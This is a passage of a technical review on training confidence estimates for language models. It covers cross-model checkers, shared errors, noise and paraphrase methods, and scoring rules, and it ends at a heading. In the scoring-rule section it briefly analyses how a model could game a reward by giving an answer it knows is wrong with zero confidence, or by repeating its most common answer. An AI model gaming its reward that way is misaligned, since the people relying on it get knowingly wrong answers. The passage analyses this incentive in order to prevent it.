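Suppose a developer wants confidence labels for one language model and uses another as a checker. Each gets 30% of a set of true-or-false questions wrong. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 9% of the questions, and if they share every error, both are wrong on 30%. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for the cases in between. If the error rates are $p_1$ and $p_2$ and the correlation between errors is $\rho$, then

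$$P(\text{both wrong}) = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)},$$

which is $0.09 + 0.21\rho$ in this example. Now let the confidence label be 1 when the checker agrees with the model's answer and 0 when it doesn't.

| Correlation of errors | Wrong answers labeled 1 | Right answers labeled 0 | Accuracy when the two agree | AUROC of the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 21% | 84% | 0.70 |
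| 0.5 | 19.5% | 10.5% | 75% | 0.60 |
| 1 | 30% | 0% | 70% | 0.50 |

If a model gets 30% of questions wrong and all its errors are stable, its own agreement labels would be close to 1 on all of those questions. An independent checker would reduce these high-confidence errors to 9% of questions, but it would also cast doubt on correct answers to 21% of questions.

The first two numeric columns add up to 30% in every row, because on true-or-false questions the label is wrong exactly when the checker is wrong. Correlation determines how those mistakes are split between false confidence and false doubt, but only a more accurate checker reduces the total.

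Agreement between two models is more informative when a question has more possible answers, because two wrong models agree only if they pick the same wrong answer. Suppose each model is right on 70% of questions, their errors are independent, and they pick the same wrong answer a third of the time when both are wrong. They would then share a wrong answer on 3% of questions, and 94% of the answers they agreed on would be right.

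### How often language models make the same mistakes

When two models are both wrong, they give the same wrong answer more often than chance would predict. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on about 14,000 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. In a larger comparison of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% if the models had chosen at random. More accurate models shared wrong answers more often, even after accounting for whether they came from the same company.

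Two models can give the same wrong answer more often than random choice predicts because some wrong options are tempting and some answer keys are wrong. Ding used a stricter baseline that preserves each model's preference for particular option letters. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the same answer on 10 of the 14 graduate-level science questions they both got wrong, or 71%, compared with an expected 38%. For Claude Opus 4.7 it was 6 of 12, which could be chance.

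A different model is still more independent than another sample from the same one. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured errors in rough numerical estimates. They had a correlation of 0.91 between two samples from one model and 0.59 between samples from two different models. If $N$ estimates have errors with correlation $\rho$, they are worth

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

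independent ones. Thirty samples from one model are therefore worth 1.1 independent estimates, and one sample from each of thirty models would be worth only about 1.7.

Models' errors look even more alike in forecasting, where *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 among GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. That figure probably overstates how many misconceptions the models share, because when an unlikely event happens, every forecaster who thought it unlikely is wrong in the same direction.

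Adding more models still leaves some errors that all of them share. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that 15 leading models were all wrong on 3.3% of a mixed set of questions. A standard statistical model based on the average correlation between pairs of models predicted 0.11%, and the gap remained when the pool had only one model from each provider. Mistakes in the answer key could explain some of the gap.

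Voting also loses correct answers that individual models give. On 98.4% of the questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

Choosing a checker from a different model family may help only slightly. Gorbett and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the activations of 15 open models to judge whether claims were true. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, that share rose slightly. It ranged from 0.5% to 29% across pairs, so developers would do better to choose a checker for its accuracy than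 for its family.

Some errors that two models share can be detected without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues asked models about pairs of claims, exactly one of which was true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72." If two models accept both claims, they must share an error. After correcting for the models' tendency to say yes, they found that such contradictions exposed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in the models' text answers, depending on the dataset. But if both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, their answers look just like correct ones. Gorbett and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, it is impossible to determine how often this happens from any number of unlabeled answers. The same limit applies to majority bias in a single model, and adding a second model only reduces the number of errors subject to that limit.

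### Cross-model agreement as a confidence signal

Agreement between models can still be a much better signal than a model's agreement with itself. In *SAC3*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) noticed that GPT-3.5 repeatedly denied that 3691 is prime, while another model got it right. They tested 500 such wrong answers. Checking GPT-3.5 against its own samples caught 48% of them, while checking it against the 33-billion-parameter model Guanaco, which also answered rephrased versions of each question, caught 94%. The test was easy because every number was prime, so a second model that always said yes would have caught every error.

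The other results were mixed. On questions about US senators, the same check caught only 46% of the wrong answers, because Guanaco often declined to answer. The check raised AUROC from 0.742 to 0.880 on HotpotQA, a set of questions that need several facts, but only from 0.705 to 0.727 on Natural Questions.

*Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on stable errors. It used five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and measured how much more a model's answers differed in meaning from other models' answers than from each other. Among the 5% of answers on which a model agreed with itself most, the wrong ones, where agreement labels fail, had significantly more disagreement from other models than the right ones did. Two samples from each of the five models also gave a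 better overall uncertainty signal than ten samples from one, so the improvement didn't come from extra sampling. Cross-model disagreement was most useful on tasks with a single correct answer.

Gorbett and Jana (2026) tested a check that takes less compute in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*. A second model reads the answer without generating its own, and the score is how improbable the answer's words are under that model. On MMLU, this score had an average AUROC of 0.73, against 0.59 for the answering model's own word-by-word uncertainty. On trivia questions without supporting text, the answering model's own uncertainty did slightly better, at 0.78 against 0.75.

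The check failed when Qwen-7B read Mistral-7B's answers to trivia questions that came with supporting text. The two models were almost equally accurate. The check had an AUROC of 0.42, which is worse than guessing, while Mistral's own uncertainty reached 0.85. Gorbett and Jana attribute failures like this to shared gaps in knowledge.

In all their pairs, the checker was at least as accurate as the model it checked, so some of the signal may come from the checker's better knowledge. On grade-school mathematics, comparing the two models' final answers gave an AUROC of 0.90 in pairs where the checker's accuracy was more than five points higher. On MMLU, though, the size of the checker's accuracy advantage made almost no difference, and some of the best results came from pairing models of similar size from different families.

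### A second view inside one model

A developer with only one model can compare how the model generates answers with how it judges them. Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025) found in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* that the two often conflict. On 1,000 trivia questions, the answer Qwen3-8B was most likely to generate matched the answer it rated most likely to be correct for only 592.

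Their method, DINCO, looks for confidence that doesn't add up. The model generates several alternative answers and judges each one in a separate request. Suppose it gives 60% to the claim that an actor was born in 1980 and 60% to the claim that he was born in 1990. Both can't be true, so the numbers are too high. DINCO divides the confidence $s(r_0)$ in the main answer by the total over all the candidates, if that total is more than 1:

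$$s_{\text{norm}}(r_0) = \frac{s(r_0)}{\max\bigl(1, \sum_j s(r_j)\bigr)}.$$

Here each year would get 50%. A small language model reduces the weight of alternatives that repeat each other or don't contradict the main answer. The final score is the average of this normalized self-judgement and ordinary agreement among samples.

| Signal | ECE, Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA | AUROC | ECE, GPT-4.1 on SimpleQA | AUROC |
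|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-judgement | 0.240 | 0.817 | 0.547 | 0.644 |
| Agreement of ten samples | 0.236 | 0.785 | 0.220 | 0.750 |
| DINCO | 0.097 | 0.879 | 0.089 | 0.786 |

With five samples and five alternative answers, DINCO beat agreement among 100 samples on TriviaQA, so the improvement came from asking a different kind of question. The method works best with access to the model's word probabilities. Without them, its AUROC for GPT-4.1 fell to 0.605, below that of agreement among samples.

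DINCO catches errors that occur because the model hasn't learned the answer and rates several candidates as plausible. Suppose a model gives 90% to Sydney as Australia's capital, 60% to Canberra and 30% to Melbourne. The total is 180%, so the normalized confidence in Sydney is 50%. If the model answers Sydney in eight of ten samples, its DINCO score is the average of 50% and 80%, or 65%.

A model with a firm misconception might instead give Sydney 97%, Canberra 2% and Melbourne 1%. These already add up to 100%, so normalization changes nothing, and if every sample says Sydney, the score is 98.5%. Wang and Stengel-Eskin also expect the totals to look similar for right answers and confident misconceptions. They use DINCO to score answers and don't train a model on the scores. As training labels, the scores should be better than agreement between samples when errors come from ignorance, but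 no better when they come from firm false beliefs.

A model's internal activations are another source of confidence labels. Cacioli trained linear probes on several layers of Gemma 3 4B to predict whether its answers were correct. The best probe, from the middle of the network, had an AUROC of 0.837, far above that of the model's stated confidence. Probes learn from graded answers, so their labels still depend on outside evidence, but a probe trained on a few thousand graded answers could label many more questions.

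Reading a model's activations with a probe seems to give more accurate judgments than asking the model in text, but not more independent ones. Gorbett and colleagues compared the two methods on pairs of models, matching how often each method labeled claims true. Both models in a pair accepted 9.1% of false claims with probes and 13.3% with text answers. The correlation between their errors was about the same, at 0.28 for probes and 0.25 for text. Gorbett and colleagues also trained a detector to find false claims among those that both probes accepted. Its AUROC was 0.82 on familiar datasets but only about 0.65 on new ones, so a developer would probably need graded answers from each new domain.

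### Do another model's labels teach self-knowledge?

A judgement from another model is an outside label, since it doesn't come from the model in training, but it can be wrong. If a developer trains a model to predict whether a checker will agree with it, the best possible report is

$$f^*(q) = P(\text{the checker agrees with the model's answer} \mid q).$$

The label still carries information about the model in training, because the checker scores that model's answer. If the model answers Sydney when asked for the capital of Australia, and the checker's answer is Canberra, the label is low. A label based only on the checker's confidence in its own answer would be high, and would train the model to predict how hard the question is for the checker.

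Even the better label improves factual calibration but worsens faithful calibration. If the checker's answer for Australia's capital was Sydney, a model that always answers Canberra would learn to report doubt. Its reported confidence would then reflect the checker's answer instead of the model's own uncertainty.

Relying on a second model may be only a small loss when predicting correctness. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) trained probes to spot invented facts in one model's text and tested them on text from other models. Their AUROC on that text was usually within 0.02 to 0.04 of their AUROC on the original model's text. Much of what a probe learns about factual errors is therefore not specific to one model. This fits the earlier evidence that other models can sometimes predict a model's behavior about as well as the model itself can.

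A fixed checker also breaks the feedback between rounds, as long as the model's answers don't change to match the checker's. The checker's mistakes stay in the labels but don't grow. But if two models train on each other's answers, they can become more similar, as Co-teaching's networks did. In the example with 30% error rates, a rise in the correlation between their errors from 0.3 to 0.9 would increase the share of questions that both get wrong from 15% to 28%, and the AUROC of their agreement would fall from 0.64 to 0.52. The developer would see the models agree more often, although neither had become more accurate.

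## Does injected noise break the loop?

A second model is useful because it can disagree with the first. A developer with only one model can try to create disagreement by adding noise, such as distorting the input, switching off parts of the network or rewording the question. Noise made self-training work much better in image classification. With language models, it helps only with errors that change when noise is added.

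### Why noise gives the student something to learn

Call the model that produces the labels the teacher and the model that trains on them the student. A network learns nothing from its own current soft labels, but noise changes that. When the teacher sees a clean image $x$ and the student sees a distorted copy $\tilde x$, the gradient is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = p_k(\tilde x) - p_k(x).$$

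Suppose the network assigns "dog" a probability of 90% on a sharp photograph and 60% on a blurred copy. Training raises the probability of "dog" on the blurred copy until the two predictions match. The student receives the blurred copy and the teacher receives the sharp one, so the student has to reach the same answer from less information. This favors features that survive the blur. But if the network wrongly assigns 90% to "cat" on the sharp photograph, training pushes the prediction on the blurred copy toward "cat" just as strongly.

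Tarvainen and Valpola (2017), in *Mean teachers are better role models*, added noise to both teacher and student. They also built the teacher by averaging the student's weights over time:

$$\theta'_t = \alpha\,\theta'_{t-1} + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_t,$$

where $\theta$ is the student's weights, $\theta'$ the teacher's, and $\alpha$ is 0.999 for most of the training. One update moves the teacher a thousandth of the way toward the student, so a passing mistake hardly affects the labels. If the student's weights stayed the same for 1,000 updates, though, the teacher would move 63% of the way toward them, along with any mistake they contain.

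With 250 labeled house numbers, the error rate was 27.8% for training on the labels alone, 9.7% when the current network was its own teacher, and 4.35% with the averaged teacher. The averaged teacher still needed noise, from either distorted images or dropout, to work passably.

In *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification*, Xie, Luong and colleagues (2019) added noise to the student but not to the teacher. A teacher trained on ImageNet, a standard set of labeled photographs, labeled images from a pool of 300 million others. A student at least as large as the teacher then trained on both sets, with distorted images, dropout and randomly skipped layers as the noise. That student became the next teacher. Accuracy reached 87.6%, 88.1% and 88.4% over three rounds, compared with 85.5% for the same network without the extra images. The last round also used more unlabeled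 images per batch, so better labels may not explain all of its gain.

A test on a smaller network isolates the effect of the noise. The two columns show results for different image distortions, so their baselines differ.

| Training | Accuracy, 1.3 million unlabeled images | Accuracy, 130 million unlabeled images |
|---|---|---|
| Labeled images only | 83.3% | 84.0% |
| Noise on the student only | 83.9% | 85.1% |
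| No noise on unlabeled images | 83.2% | 84.3% |
| Noise on student and teacher | 83.7% | 84.4% |

Without noise, the student gained nothing in the smaller experiment and 0.3 points in the larger one. Three rounds of relabeling didn't cause the collapse seen in vote training, but every student also trained on more than a million true labels.

Zou, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Confidence Regularized Self-Training*, limited confidence directly instead of adding noise. They adapted networks trained on computer-generated images to real photographs. One version softens each pseudo-label. If all classes have the same selection cutoff, the label for class $k$ is

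$$\hat y_k = \frac{p_k^{1/\alpha}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/\alpha}}.$$

At their setting of $\alpha = 0.25$, a prediction of 50% cat, 30% dog and 20% fox becomes a label of 87% cat, 11% dog and 2% fox. This label is softer than a hard label, but training on it still makes the network more certain, and the wrong class still has the highest probability. The other version keeps hard labels and adds a penalty for outputs far from uniform. With 12 classes, that penalty lowers the ideal output for the labeled class from 100% to 92%.

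The penalty lowered confidence more in wrong predictions than in right ones. In a test on street scenes, average confidence in wrong predictions fell from 71.6% to a still high 66.3% after the first round, while confidence in right ones fell from 85.5% to 84.5%. On a 12-class set of objects, accuracy improved modestly, from 76.4% to 77.9%.

### When self-training removes wrong labels

*Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2020) proves that a student can become more accurate than its teacher without any new true labels. The proof makes two assumptions and depends on which images are neighbors. Two images are neighbors if a small distortion of one can closely resemble a small distortion of the other.

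*Expansion* means that every small group of images within a class has many neighbors in that class. If $V$ is the group, $N(V)$ its neighborhood (which includes the group itself) and $P_i$ the share of class $i$, then

$$P_i(N(V)) \ge \min\{c\,P_i(V),\,1\}.$$

With $c = 6$, a group that makes up 5% of the dog pictures must have a neighborhood that covers at least 30% of them.

*Separation* means that distortions rarely turn an image of one class into an image of another. This can happen for at most a fraction $\mu$ of images.

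The student minimizes a weighted sum of two quantities: how often it disagrees with the pseudo-labels, and how often a distortion changes its prediction. If the teacher mislabels less than a third of every class and $c$ is greater than 3, the best student satisfies

$$\mathrm{Err}(\text{student}) \le \frac{2}{c-1}\,\mathrm{Err}(\text{teacher}) + \frac{2c}{c-1}\,\mu.$$

If the teacher is wrong on 10% of each class, $c$ is 6 and $\mu$ is 0.1%, the student's error is at most 4.2%. At $c = 3$ the first fraction equals 1, so the theorem no longer guarantees any improvement.

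A simplified example shows why this works. Suppose a teacher labels 90 of 100 dog pictures "dog" and the other 10 "wolf", and chains of neighbors connect all 100. A student whose predictions never change between neighbors must give every picture the same label. It learns "dog", because that contradicts only 10 pseudo-labels while "wolf" would contradict 90, and so it corrects the teacher's 10 mistakes.

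Now suppose the 10 mislabeled pictures all show huskies in snow and are neighbors only of one another. The student can label those 10 "wolf" and the other 90 "dog", matching every pseudo-label and keeping its predictions the same under any distortion, so correcting the mistakes would increase its loss. Expansion fails because the neighborhood of the 10 pictures is no larger than the group itself.

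A stable error can resemble the huskies. If we treat rewordings of a question as its neighbors, a model that answers Sydney however someone asks for Australia's capital has no correct neighbor to learn from. Widening the neighborhood might help, since the model could know that Australia's parliament sits in Canberra. But the wider neighborhood might also include a question about Australia's largest city, which has a different right answer, and separation would then fail.

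Wei and colleagues support the expansion assumption for photographs by using an image generator to find correctly classified neighbors of misclassified images. That evidence doesn't cover questions asked of a language model. The theorem is also only about which class the student picks, so it doesn't guarantee good calibration even when its assumptions hold.

### Sampling temperature

The simplest way to add noise to a language model is to raise its sampling temperature. For an answer chosen in one step, temperature $T$ changes the probabilities by the same formula that Zou and colleagues use to soften labels, with $T$ in place of $\alpha$. At $T = 2$, an answer with 98% probability against one alternative drops to 87.5%, whether or not it is correct, and the most likely answer stays the most likely. Over a long chain of reasoning, temperature affects every word, so the most common final answer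 can change, but nothing makes the change favor the correct answer.

In *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested how much information repeated samples add beyond a model's fixed preference among answers. For each question, they used some runs to estimate how often a model gives each answer. They then simulated independent draws at those rates and compared the level of agreement with that in a separate run whose most common answer was wrong. For five open-weight models on two benchmarks, with 32 samples per run, the simulation reproduced essentially all of the agreement on wrong answers.

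For the GPT-4.1 family, the simulation explained 81% to 93% of the agreement on graduate-level science questions but only 59% to 78% on competition mathematics. Those samples came from Ding's course, whose participants used their own prompts, so the model's preferences may have shifted with the prompt. Zhang and colleagues can't separate that explanation from differences between the models.

Samples are least useful where the model is most certain. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) examined only answers to which a model gave at least 95% probability. For these answers, agreement among samples predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.535 for Mistral-7B and 0.516 for Qwen-8B. The entropy of the model's final-layer probabilities did better, at 0.686 and 0.732, so a little information about errors remained in the small probabilities that ten samples would rarely reveal.

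### Rewording the question

A developer can instead word the question in several ways and measure how often the answers agree. *SPUQ* (2024) computes a confidence score by varying both wording and temperature. *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (2026) uses the share of five wordings for which the model gives the chosen answer. Such a score is still an agreement label, but it is based on a sample of question wordings as well as answers.

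Let $q_w$ be the probability that the model gives its main answer under wording $w$. Repeated sampling estimates $q_w$ for one wording, while paraphrasing estimates the average over wordings. If we record 1 whenever the model gives the main answer and 0 otherwise, the variance splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_w[q_w(1-q_w)]}_{\text{within wordings}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_w(q_w)}_{\text{between wordings}}.$$

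Sampling one wording repeatedly can't detect the second part. The table gives the expected labels for four questions with two possible answers each. For the third question, the model gives the wrong answer 98% of the time under half the wordings, including the original, and 2% of the time under the rest.

| Answer to the original question | Repeated samples | Temperature of 2 | Reworded questions |
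|---|---|---|---|
| Right and firm | 98% | 88% | 98% |
| Unsure | 60% | 55% | 60% |
| Wrong, but only under some wordings | 98% | 88% | 50% |
| Wrong under every wording | 98% | 88% | 98% |

Paraphrasing exposes the third answer, which looks certain under repeated sampling, but it can't distinguish the fourth from the first. It can also cast doubt on a right answer that depends on the wording.

In *Mapping from Meaning*, Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared resampling one wording of a question with sampling across paraphrases, drawing the same number of answers each way (for example, six answers to one wording or one answer to each of six wordings). On questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions, paraphrasing gave a better uncertainty signal without lowering accuracy. They call this better calibration, but they used AUROC, which measures discrimination. AUROC also pools all errors, so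 we can't tell from the gain how many stable errors the new wordings exposed.

In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) show more clearly which errors depend on the prompt. They changed features such as the order of the options in multiple-choice questions. The model's answer was the option whose text it assigned the highest probability, so repeating an identical prompt would never have changed the answer. The table shows results for three of the older open models they tested.

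| Model | Med-HALT accuracy | Med-HALT answers that changed | TruthfulQA accuracy | TruthfulQA answers that changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 29% | 52% | 20% | 23% |
| Pythia-12B | 28% | 50% | 20% | 20% |
| Bloom-7.1B | 29% | 56% | 23% | 18% |

On Med-HALT, a set of medical questions, the models often seemed to be guessing. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, most wrong answers stayed the same however the prompt changed. GPT-NeoX was wrong on about 80% of TruthfulQA questions on average, but its answer changed on only 23%, so it gave the same wrong answer under every prompt on at least 57%. Ganesh and colleagues conclude that existing methods for detecting false answers mostly detect inconsistency.

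More varied instructions don't necessarily make errors more independent. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) assigned different strategies, such as working backwards, to repeated attempts at competition mathematics. No change to the prompts changed the accuracy of the vote across attempts by more than about two points, while two models differed by eight points. The same attempts could still give a better confidence signal, which vote accuracy doesn't measure.

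A targeted change to the question may affect errors that random rewording does not. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) removes a keyword that strongly influences the answer, then measures how the model responds to further changes. Suppose a question about Australia's capital mentions a harbor, and the model answers Sydney because of that word. Removing it might change the answer to Canberra. The method works best when a few words in the question cause the error. It needs a classifier trained on whether the model's original answers were correct, so it depends on outside labels.

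### Changing the answer instead of the question

A model's reported confidence should change when the answer changes. If it reports the same confidence for Sydney as for Canberra as Australia's capital, at least one of the figures must be badly wrong. *ADVICE* (Seo, Lim and Kim, 2025) tested this by giving two models different answers to the same question and comparing the confidence they assigned to each. The two distributions were often nearly identical. The models also gave the answer little attention when producing the confidence figure.

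ADVICE trains models to take the answer into account. Seo and colleagues sampled 4,000 trivia questions and kept those that the model answered correctly with the randomness off. For each one, they paired the right answer with a wrong answer sampled from the same model. This produced about 1,000 to 2,000 examples per model. Let $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ be the average confidence the model assigns to the right and wrong answers, and let $D$ be the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how much the two confidence distributions differ. Besides a term that preserves the model's ability to answer, the loss is

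$$\max(0,\,0.6 - D) + \max\bigl(0,\,1-(\mu_+-\mu_-)\bigr) + \bigl|1-(\mu_++\mu_-)\bigr|.$$

The first term separates the two distributions, the second puts the right answer higher, and the third makes the two averages add up to 100%. The table compares ADVICE with the untrained models and with ConfTuner, a method that trains confidence directly on correctness. None of the training questions came from MMLU.

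| Model and dataset | ECE before | ECE, ADVICE | AUROC before | AUROC, ADVICE | AUROC, ConfTuner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, TriviaQA | 0.169 | 0.104 | 0.562 | 0.770 | 0.663 |
| Mistral-7B, TriviaQA | 0.328 | 0.145 | 0.516 | 0.747 | 0.803 |
| Gemma-2-9B, TriviaQA | 0.219 | 0.062 | 0.527 | 0.774 | 0.827 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | 0.269 | 0.086 | 0.508 | 0.692 | 0.582 |
| Mistral-7B, MMLU | 0.353 | 0.287 | 0.515 | 0.627 | 0.708 |
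| Gemma-2-9B, MMLU | 0.210 | 0.056 | 0.501 | 0.659 | 0.757 |

ADVICE greatly improved on the untrained models, and accuracy barely changed for the two models that Seo and colleagues checked. Its AUROC was only 0.58 to 0.59 on LogiQA, a set of logic questions. When the researchers replaced the answer with blank padding, the untrained models still stated high confidence, while the trained ones stated much less, which shows that the training made confidence depend on the answer.

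A confidence estimate can ignore the model's answer and still be well calibrated, as EliCal's was after training on outside labels, although Seo and colleagues call this answer-independence a primary cause of overconfidence. Such an estimate can show how reliable the model's usual answer is, but it gives the same confidence to a less common answer to the same question.

The bigger limitation is the choice of training questions. In every pair, the right answer is the one the model gives with the randomness off, and the wrong answer is an alternative. A model could satisfy the loss by learning to give high confidence to its preferred answer and low confidence to any other, without learning anything about correctness. On a stable error, it would then give high confidence to the wrong answer. Like Cacioli's filter, ADVICE excludes every question whose main answer is wrong, but it avoids the same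 collapse because the added wrong answers serve as low-confidence examples.

### Averaging out errors and exposing them

EliCal's model learned nearly as well from two samples per question as from twenty, so more samples or an averaged teacher would have little random error left to correct. Softening the labels with a higher temperature, mixup or the methods of Zou and colleagues can reduce general overconfidence, but it doesn't identify which confident answers are wrong.

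Rewording the question or shuffling the options can expose a systematic error if it changes the model's answer, but a misconception that persists through all these changes still gets a high confidence label. Labels based on these changes are worth the extra work when many errors depend on the prompt, as on Med-HALT, but not when most errors are misconceptions, as on TruthfulQA. ADVICE addresses a reporting failure, where the model's confidence doesn't reflect which answer it gave.

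Training a model to be consistent can also destroy the evidence that paraphrasing provides. Xin, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, found that training on paraphrases made uncertainty estimates more stable under rewording. That is useful when the estimates are good, but stable estimates can still be wrong. If a developer trains the answers themselves to agree across wordings, as Noisy Student does across image distortions, a model that says Canberra under most wordings may learn to say it under all of them. The same training can teach a model that mostly says Sydney to repeat that error under every wording, so that paraphrasing no longer exposes it. A developer who wants paraphrase labels should therefore compute them before any such training.

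## How much outside evidence is needed, and how can entrenchment be detected?

If a model gives the same wrong answer however the question is worded, and other models share the mistake, only an outside judgement of correctness can expose it. A developer can use such judgements in the answers the model trains on, in the targets for its confidence, or in a correction after training.

Training on true answers can eliminate a stable error because it changes what the model says, but it doesn't necessarily improve the model's calibration. Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026), in *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, trained Qwen3-1.7B on its own answers to 3,000 trivia questions for five rounds. They measured confidence on separate multiple-choice questions, using a correction that had made the original model roughly calibrated. When they replaced half of the training answers with reference answers, accuracy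 stayed at 57%, but the model ended up 19 points underconfident.

Training on confidence targets teaches the model to assign low confidence to a wrong answer without correcting the answer itself. EliCal needed reference answers to only 1,000 questions to do this. Correcting confidence after training needs even fewer reference answers, but it can do less.

### What a scoring rule rewards

A *scoring rule* turns a stated confidence and an outcome into a penalty. Suppose a model states confidence $s$ in an answer that is right with probability $p$. Any one answer is simply right or wrong, so $p$ here means the share of right answers among those that look alike to the model. The expected Brier and logarithmic penalties are

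$$p(1-s)^2 + (1-p)s^2 = (s-p)^2 + p(1-p),$$

$$-p\ln s-(1-p)\ln(1-s).$$

The first is lowest at $s=p$. The second has slope $(s-p)/\bigl(s(1-s)\bigr)$, so it is also lowest there. Statisticians call such rules *proper* because a model does best by reporting the true probability.

The algebra also applies to outcomes other than correctness. If the outcome is whether another sample matches the answer, which happens with probability $g$, both penalties are lowest at $s=g$, so the same rule rewards the model for reporting its agreement rate.

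The earlier model answers 60 questions correctly on every sample and makes 25 stable errors. If its internal state doesn't distinguish between these two groups, training on real outcomes moves its stated confidence to 60/85, or 71%, on all 85 answers, while training on agreement moves it to 97%. If its internal state does distinguish them, outcome training can move confidence toward 100% on the right answers and toward zero on the stable errors, while agreement training moves it to 100% and 90%.

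The two rules differ in how they penalize wrong answers given with near-certainty. For a wrong answer stated with 90% confidence, the penalty is 0.81 under the Brier rule and 2.3 under the logarithmic rule. At 99% confidence, the penalties are 0.98 and 4.6, and the logarithmic penalty has no upper limit.

That matters when training can also change the answers. Under a Brier penalty alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer it knows to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, prevent this by adding a point for a right answer. With $y=1$ for right and 0 for wrong, the reward is

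$$R = y-(s-y)^2.$$

When the model reports the confidence that maximizes its expected reward, $s=p$, that reward is $p-p(1-p)=p^2$, so an answer that is more likely to be right always has a higher expected reward. With the logarithmic penalty instead, the expected reward is zero for an answer that is certain to be wrong, and negative for an answer whose chance of being right is above zero but below about 65%. A model whose best answer has a 60% chance of being right would therefore get a higher expected reward by giving an answer it knows is wrong and reporting zero confidence in it.

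If $y$ recorded agreement instead of correctness, the expected reward would be $g^2$. The model could then increase its reward by giving its most common answer more often. This same feedback reinforced wrong answers in vote training.

### Training confidence on real outcomes

*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) uses the logarithmic rule safely. The model answers first and then states its confidence on a scale from 0 to 10. Reinforcement learning rewards only the tokens that state the confidence, so the answer isn't trained, and a limit near each end of the scale keeps the penalty finite.

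Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, use supervised training on 2,000 questions, with one graded answer each. Suppose a developer trained a model with the ordinary text loss to write "100%" after right answers and "0%" after wrong ones. For answers that are right two-thirds of the time, the model would learn to write "100%" two-thirds of the time, and never "67%". ConfTuner avoids this by averaging the Brier penalty over every figure the model might write:

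$$\ell = \sum_{i=0}^{100} q_i\left(y-\frac{i}{100}\right)^2,$$

where $q_i$ is the probability that the model gives to the figure $i$%. The expected penalty is lowest when all the probability is on the figure closest to $p$, which is 67% here.

Damani and colleagues used the reward $R$ to train answers and confidence together, in a method called RLCR. They trained on 20,000 HotpotQA questions and removed some of the supporting paragraphs so that the model would often lack the information it needed. The table compares each trained model with the model before training.

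| Method and model | Test questions | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarding Doubt, Llama-3-8B | TriviaQA (used in training) | 0.346 | 0.023 | 0.586 | 0.859 |
| | MedQA | 0.448 | 0.115 | 0.508 | 0.665 |
| | CommonsenseQA | 0.282 | 0.293 | 0.543 | 0.639 |
| ConfTuner, Llama-3.1-8B | HotpotQA (used in training) | 0.480 | 0.041 | 0.688 | 0.738 |
| | TriviaQA | 0.190 | 0.039 | 0.602 | 0.682 |
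| | TruthfulQA | 0.377 | 0.196 | 0.543 | 0.574 |
| RLCR, Qwen2.5-7B | HotpotQA (used in training) | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.54 | 0.69 |
| | Average of six other datasets | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.54 | 0.68 |

On the datasets used in training, all three models ended with an ECE below 0.05. RLCR's accuracy on HotpotQA was 62.1%, while a model rewarded only for right answers reached 63.0% but had an ECE of 0.37. Rewarding Doubt left accuracy at 63%, and its model's confidence ranked trivia answers better than agreement among samples did (an AUROC of 0.859 against 0.821), which the model could hardly have learned from agreement labels.

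The gains shrink on unfamiliar questions. Rewarding Doubt didn't improve ECE on CommonsenseQA. On TruthfulQA, where many errors are misconceptions, ConfTuner halved Llama's ECE but barely improved its ranking of answers. Two other models did reach an AUROC of 0.69 on TruthfulQA, though. Results also vary by model. After ConfTuner training, Qwen2.5-7B's ECE on HotpotQA fell from 0.63 but was still 0.42.

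*RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) tested RLCR again, this time with training on mathematics. Qwen2.5-7B's ECE on other subjects fell from 0.49 to 0.20, but its AUROC there was only 0.54. The paper's own method also has the model rate its confidence in its reasoning, and penalizes confidence in reasoning that led to a wrong answer. This lowered ECE further, to 0.16, but left AUROC at 0.54. With the stronger Qwen3-8B, AUROC on other subjects was 0.66 for RLCR and 0.69 for the new method. Lower overall confidence seems to carry over to new subjects more easily than the ability to pick out wrong answers.

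### What a temperature can fix

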